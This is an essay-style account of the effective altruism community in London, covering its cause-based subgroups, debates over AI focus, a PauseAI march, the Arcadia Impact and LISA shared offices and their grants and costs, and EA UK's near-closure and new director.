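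Nash and lynn write that London has many small effective altruism communities, based on causes, workplaces and interests, rather than one main one. Someone could spend years in one and rarely meet people from the others. People in finance meet every few months and people in technology every month or two. There are groups for doctors, Christians and people interested in politics, a chat for development professionals, and meetups for football and board games. Founders Pledge and the finance group continue the older interest in giving money away. Researchers in technical alignment, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend, have had their own social at Newspeak House in Bethnal Green.

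The answer also depends on whom you count. Nash and lynn estimated that 200 to 300 people worked at effective altruist organisations in London, but they didn't break the total down by cause. Most people interested in the movement worked elsewhere, in business, the civil service, universities or medicine. DeepMind and the AI Security Institute are not effective altruist organisations, though some of their staff are involved in the movement. The London community looks much more focused on AI if you count those staff than if you count only people at the charities.

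Some members think AI gets too much attention. *Updates on Community Health Survey Results* (Moss, Jamie E and Sleegers, 2024) found that disagreements about causes, including too much focus on AI and existential risk, were among the main reasons for dissatisfaction with the movement. Peter Singer had warned by 2019 that making existential risk the public face of effective altruism could keep it from becoming a broad movement. A speaker at EA Global, one of the movement's conferences, argued in *How sure are we about this AI stuff* (2018) that the usual case for working on AI had missing steps and was weaker than it first seemed.

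Support for AI as a cause also grew among ordinary respondents, so funders and leaders weren't simply imposing it on an unwilling membership. This is the best reply to the complaint about attention, but it answers only part of it. Members can agree that AI is extremely important and still want a local group where other causes get attention, especially if newcomers are more interested in poverty or climate change than the regulars are.

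### The King's Cross march

Concern about AI in London has also spread to people with no connection to effective altruism. In February 2026 around 300 people, by the organisers' count, marched through King's Cross past the offices of OpenAI and other technology companies. PauseAI UK, which campaigns for a global pause in developing more powerful AI, organised the march with several other groups and called it the largest protest ever solely about the risks of AI. About a year earlier, its biggest protest had drawn fewer than 50 people.

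Not all of the marchers were worried about extinction. Another organiser, Pull the Plug, campaigns against the harm AI already does, and PauseAI UK said the two groups turned out in equal numbers. PauseAI UK has some ties to the older community. It invited speakers from the AI safety world to its London conference in 2025 and appealed for donations on the EA Forum. But it said a large share of its members had never campaigned before. It seeks out such people through protests, talks and letters to MPs, whereas Nash's group had stopped trying to recruit large numbers of people years earlier.

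## What did the shared offices change, and what was left for the local group?

For its first ten years the London group brought people together mainly through events, online groups and one-to-one meetings. Two shared offices then let people from different organisations see each other every working day. London EA Hub (LEAH) opened one in 2022 for people working on any of the movement's causes. The London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA) opened the other in September 2023 for AI safety alone. Open Philanthropy gave both of them large grants.

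### LEAH becomes Arcadia Impact

LEAH ran an office and supported student groups at Imperial, King's, University College and the London School of Economics. Good Ventures' notice *London Effective Altruism Hub* records $445,000 for the office and the student groups in November 2022. Good Ventures is a foundation that funds many of the grants Open Philanthropy recommends. In May 2023 the office moved to a building near Farringdon station.

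The organisation renamed itself Arcadia Impact around the start of 2024. By then, more than 200 students had applied to the groups' reading courses. Arcadia also ran Safe AI London, which helps people find careers that reduce AI risk. Later that year, its projects included LASR Labs (London AI Safety Research Labs), a training programme for researchers.

When Arcadia Impact appealed for donations towards the office's rent in 2024, it published detailed costs. It had spent £140,090 over the previous year. The office had 25 desks and its sign-in system had recorded 5,617 visits, so the total works out at £467 per desk per month and about £25 per recorded visit, as Arcadia Impact reported. Rent took 76% of the money, or about £106,500, and food took another 21.4%, a little over £5 per visit.

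The total excludes pay for the staff who managed the office, which took them about ten hours a week. But people often forgot to sign in, and Arcadia thought the visit count was about 20% too low, which would put the cost per visit closer to £20.

Arcadia had asked for help with six months' rent, and the donations covered about a week and a half, so the office still needed large grants. It later moved to a bigger space in the same building, with about 35 desks, and started charging users, offering discounts to those who couldn't afford the fees. The cost per desk fell to £360 a month.

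By about early 2026 Arcadia had refocused its main programmes on AI safety. It put the office under Impact First, its new project for students and people early in their careers, and renamed the office the Impact First Coworking Space. London Effective Giving Community's *Quarterly Strategy Sprint (Q3'26) + Social*, a listing for an event in Hatton Garden, still calls the office LEAH and gives its users' causes as global health, animal welfare and emerging catastrophic risks. So the office still seems to serve people working on causes other than AI.

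### LISA

LISA's founders wanted to help people who had finished their training in AI safety and had nowhere to go next. Fox, Brozowski and colleagues argued that strong graduates of relevant PhDs and of MATS, a programme that pairs new researchers with mentors, often struggled to find work because there were so few jobs. Those who carried on independently would lack colleagues to criticise their ideas or help with a software problem, and would have to set up the legal structure for receiving a grant themselves. LISA offered desks, meals, talks by well-known researchers and help with immigration. It also planned to handle grants for new organisations.

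Early residents included Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception and other dangerous behaviour, and BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety. MATS used the office for an extension of its programme, and ARENA, which teaches technical skills, ran courses there. LISA later also listed the Pivotal research fellowship. Short-term visitors paid nothing, while long-term residents paid rates that depended on their circumstances.

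Fox and colleagues also responded to the objection that the best researchers would take jobs in industry instead. They said they would count that as a success, but also that companies left many promising lines of research unsupported. They were already planning a move to larger premises, and by August 2024 Nash and lynn listed LISA in Shoreditch. It was a registered charity by March 2025, according to Open Philanthropy's *London Initiative for Safe AI*, the notice of its largest grant.

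An EA Forum reader asked Arcadia Impact whether to recommend its office or LISA to someone working on AI safety. Arcadia replied that most of its users worked independently or were the only person there from their organisation, whereas LISA hosted whole organisations and training programmes. Arcadia's AI events were for students and young professionals new to the subject, while LISA concentrated on people already doing relevant research. Arcadia's office also served people working on a wider range of causes. A few people had signed up to both offices.

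At that time the two organisations had not worked together on any project. They later became more closely connected through LASR Labs, which became one of Arcadia's programmes and has trained researchers at LISA.

### The grants

Open Philanthropy's seven grants to the two organisations come to about $5.9 million, of which LISA received $3.4 million and Arcadia $2.5 million.

| Date | Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
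|---|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | LEAH | $445,000 | Student groups and shared office |
| November 2023 | Arcadia Impact | £318,410 ($405,254) | Student groups and shared office |
| Probably by July 2024 | LISA | £640,000 ($821,248) | Shared office, over two years |
| Probably by July 2024 | LISA | $237,000 | General support |
| July 2024 | LISA | £563,600 ($739,105) | General support |
| October 2024 | Arcadia Impact | £1,256,600 ($1,635,580) | Shared office, student groups and AI safety projects |
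| March 2025 | LISA | £1,268,000 ($1,647,005) | General support |

LISA received four separate grants. Open Philanthropy gave £640,000 specifically for the office and $237,000 as general support. Good Ventures' *London Initiative for Safe AI* dates another grant, of £563,600, to July 2024 and mentions earlier support from November 2023, so at least one of the £640,000 and $237,000 grants was probably made then.

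Arcadia's grants also became more focused on AI. The first was for effective altruism groups, and Open Philanthropy categorised it as "growing and empowering the EA community". A year later Open Philanthropy funded "effective altruism and AI safety groups" at the same four universities, with the stated aim of building a community focused on reducing global catastrophic risks. Good Ventures' *Arcadia Impact*, the notice of the third grant, names Safe AI London and LASR Labs. Some of this may reflect how Open Philanthropy was reorganising its own programmes. But the funder was now paying for AI work by an organisation it had first funded for general community building. This is clearer evidence of a funder's influence in London than anything from before 2019.

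### Do shared offices help?

Most of the evidence comes from the offices themselves. In June 2024, 57 users of Arcadia's office estimated that working there gave them an average of 6.8 extra productive hours a week. Arcadia multiplied this by 45.1, the average number of different people who came each week, and by 4.3 weeks to get 1,319 extra hours a month. At $50 an hour, those hours would be worth about $66,000 (£50,700), more than four times the office's monthly cost of about £11,700.

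Arcadia called the measure noisy, and there are good reasons to think it was too high. People who got little from the office had probably stopped coming, and those who answered knew that the office needed money. Londoners had also overestimated effects on themselves in the surveys from Sam Hilton's funded year.

The calculation still leaves plenty of room for error. If an hour is worth $50, the average user needs to gain only about an hour and a half a week for the office to cover its costs, or slightly more once the managers' pay is included. That seems plausible for someone who would otherwise work at a kitchen table, but less so for someone who would otherwise rent a desk in an ordinary shared office. The survey average doesn't separate these two groups.

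Fees are another test of what the office is worth to its users. Arcadia expected them to cover about a third of the costs, but over the following year they covered about 15%, which would be roughly £22,000, far less than the claimed benefit. However, Arcadia gave generous discounts to students and people at small charities, and people can benefit a lot from a desk they can't afford. Use of the office fell only slightly when charging began.

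The other main claim made for the offices is that people make useful contacts there. In a later survey by Arcadia Impact, 39 users reported making an average of 9.5 new connections, of which they considered 4.7 impactful. One person had found a part-time job through a meeting in the office. Fox and colleagues reported that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the government's AI Safety Institute had hired people from LISA. But LISA mostly admits researchers who already have a good record, and some of them would surely have got such jobs anyway. A fairer test would compare people LISA only just accepted with people it only just turned away.

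### From EA London to EA UK

In 2022, as the first shared office opened, the local group expanded to cover the whole country and renamed itself EA UK. Only about 14% of Britain's 67 million people lived in London, Oxford and Cambridge, the three cities with paid organisers, according to the proposal. People didn't need to be in London to use much of what the group offered, such as career conversations and the newsletter, but those elsewhere might not feel entitled to ask a London group for help. A national group could also keep in touch with members who moved.

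Other countries already had national groups. Britain had never had one, partly because its city groups started so early and partly because CEA did some of the work national groups do elsewhere. Under the proposal, EA UK would leave student groups to other organisations and would not manage other local groups. The anticipated drawbacks included that Londoners might get less attention and that people outside the main cities might feel neglected if most jobs and events remained in those cities.

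The second worry was probably the more realistic one, because the work stayed mostly in London. Lynn Tan joined David Nash as co-director in 2022, but EA UK's report for the year to March 2025 still describes the people it served as "primarily in London", and the Charity Commission register gives the charity's area as "Throughout London". Nash and Tan found few active groups outside London, Oxford and Cambridge, though people had tried to start some, without much uptake.

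The Charity Commission gives EA UK's income for that year as £136,491 and its spending as £77,081. Spending was down 44% from £138,780 the year before, which had been about the cost of Arcadia's office. According to the *Effective Altruism UK Trustees’ Annual Report*, the group held £99,430 for community building, enough for about 18 months, but CEA had paid a significant part of this in advance for later periods. EA UK also passed small sums to other projects, including £3,000 to SoGive, which researches charities.

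The trustees roughly estimated that one-to-one coaching took 30% of staff and volunteer time, more than any other activity, and that the group's own events and programmes took 20%. The annual report's section on achievements covers all of this community building in one sentence, which says that EA UK provided coaching and organised events. EA UK had intended to measure much more. Its *Effective Altruism UK Theory of Change* lists possible measures such as feedback three months and a year after a meeting, a yearly survey of members, and asking employers whether the group had influenced their hiring. Hilton's group had published a count of pledges and career changes in 2017, but a donor in 2025 would have found no comparable figures in the annual report.

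### The case for closing

In June 2025 the board advertised for a successor to EA UK's departing director. The new director would run a one-person organisation, with at least nine months of funding and the freedom to write their own strategy (abrahamrowe, 2025, *EA UK is hiring a new Director!*).

The next day David Nash (2025), in *DavidNash's Quick takes*, invited readers to argue him out of closing EA UK. He wrote that it would probably close unless someone suitable proposed a compelling strategy, even though it still had money. He thought effective altruism's success in Britain had left a general group with fewer easy ways to be useful. CEA ran the conferences. LEAH, LISA and Ambitious Impact had desks for more than 100 people between them. Arcadia and CEA supported students, Ambitious Impact helped start new organisations, and CEA and the organisations concerned dealt with the press.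 Anyone taking over EA UK would need to find a gap that nobody else was likely to fill.

JDBauman suggested that the local group could hold first conversations with people who are new to effective altruism and didn't come to it through a university group. Bauman thought EA UK might well be worth a yearly budget of 100,000 if it were only one gifted organiser who held a few hundred of these meetings a year and connected people to useful resources. The comment gives no currency, but if the figure is in pounds, 300 meetings would cost about £330 each. Hilton's group had paid about £1,600 for each large change of behaviour, so roughly one meeting in five would have to produce a change of that size to match it. That is a demanding standard, although inflation since 2017 and any smaller benefits would lower it.

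Patrick Gruban, drawing on experience at EA Germany, doubted that this work needed a British organisation. The meetings seemed to be remote, so one European body could hold them for several countries with one director and one set of records. Gruban suspected that some national groups existed mainly because someone had once founded them. Another reader, NickLaing, asked whether the community would decline without a director. Kestrel pointed out that donations covered about 30% of the group's costs without fundraising, which was enough to pay someone part-time.

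I think Bauman's reply is the best answer to Nash's list, because most of the services Nash lists are for students or people already involved. EA Global and LISA select whom they admit, and Arcadia's office takes applications. A nurse or an accountant who left university years ago and has just heard of effective altruism would struggle to find a way in through any of them. Gruban's point is harder to answer for video calls, but a European organisation would be less able to introduce that person to a room of Londoners.

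### A new director

The board chose Gergő Gáspár, who took over in January 2026. EA UK announced the appointment on 12 February. Gáspár had started a student group in Budapest that grew into a national one, EA Hungary, and founded AI Safety Hungary in 2022. He had also been a part-time director of the European Network for AI Safety for two years and co-founded a marketing agency for organisations that recruit people into effective altruism and AI safety.

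Shortly before the announcement, in *The Three Pillars* (gergo, 2026), Gáspár had recommended that local and national groups in both fields offer introductory courses to bring in new people, individual advice for the most motivated of them, and introductions between members. He estimated that between one and five of every 100 people who take an introductory course eventually move into work on effective altruism or AI safety. He therefore advised organisers to concentrate on a few promising people and not to feel bad when most of the others drift away.

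He also thought most introductory talks weren't worth the effort, because people can enjoy a talk and then carry on as before. Hilton's attendance data are consistent with this, since talks brought back fewer newcomers than socials did. Gáspár was sceptical of calls with complete newcomers too, but he made an exception for people who get in touch themselves, so his view doesn't seem to count against Bauman's idea. He reasoned that writing to an organisation shows more commitment than agreeing to a call after picking up a leaflet.

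When he took the job, Gáspár said his priority was to apply this thinking in Britain. EA UK's April update, which he avoided calling a strategy, described his progress. EA UK was taking calls from people who found its website or came from organisations such as 80,000 Hours, and coaching some of them through longer career changes. It had held a newcomers' meetup in London with Impact First, because people had told Gáspár that the city's community was hard to enter without knowing someone. It also ran a shared online calendar, mostly of other organisers' events, to help London's separate groups find each other.

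The courses, the first of Gáspár's pillars, had not started. He wanted to run some for newcomers and some for people who had finished an introductory course and didn't know what to do next, a stage he called a "valley of death". Nash had put less effort into finding new people. EA UK then consisted of Gáspár and a part-time virtual assistant, and he planned to hire one more person by the end of the year. Other organisations were sending him only a few people, and he wanted more.

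EA UK also helped CEA plan a national conference for September 2026. In *Where should we hold EAGxUK 2026 (September)?*, gergo (2026) was still asking people in February where they would travel from. The conference seems to have become *EAGxOxford 2026*, which CEA describes on its website as being for the community in Britain and Ireland and open to people who are just starting out.

EA UK's services in April were for people interested in any cause and included advice on giving, although Gáspár's background might have led people to expect a move towards AI safety like Arcadia's. In August gergo posted about helping newcomers find their way around the movement, and in September about "principles-first" community building, the approach that CEA also takes.
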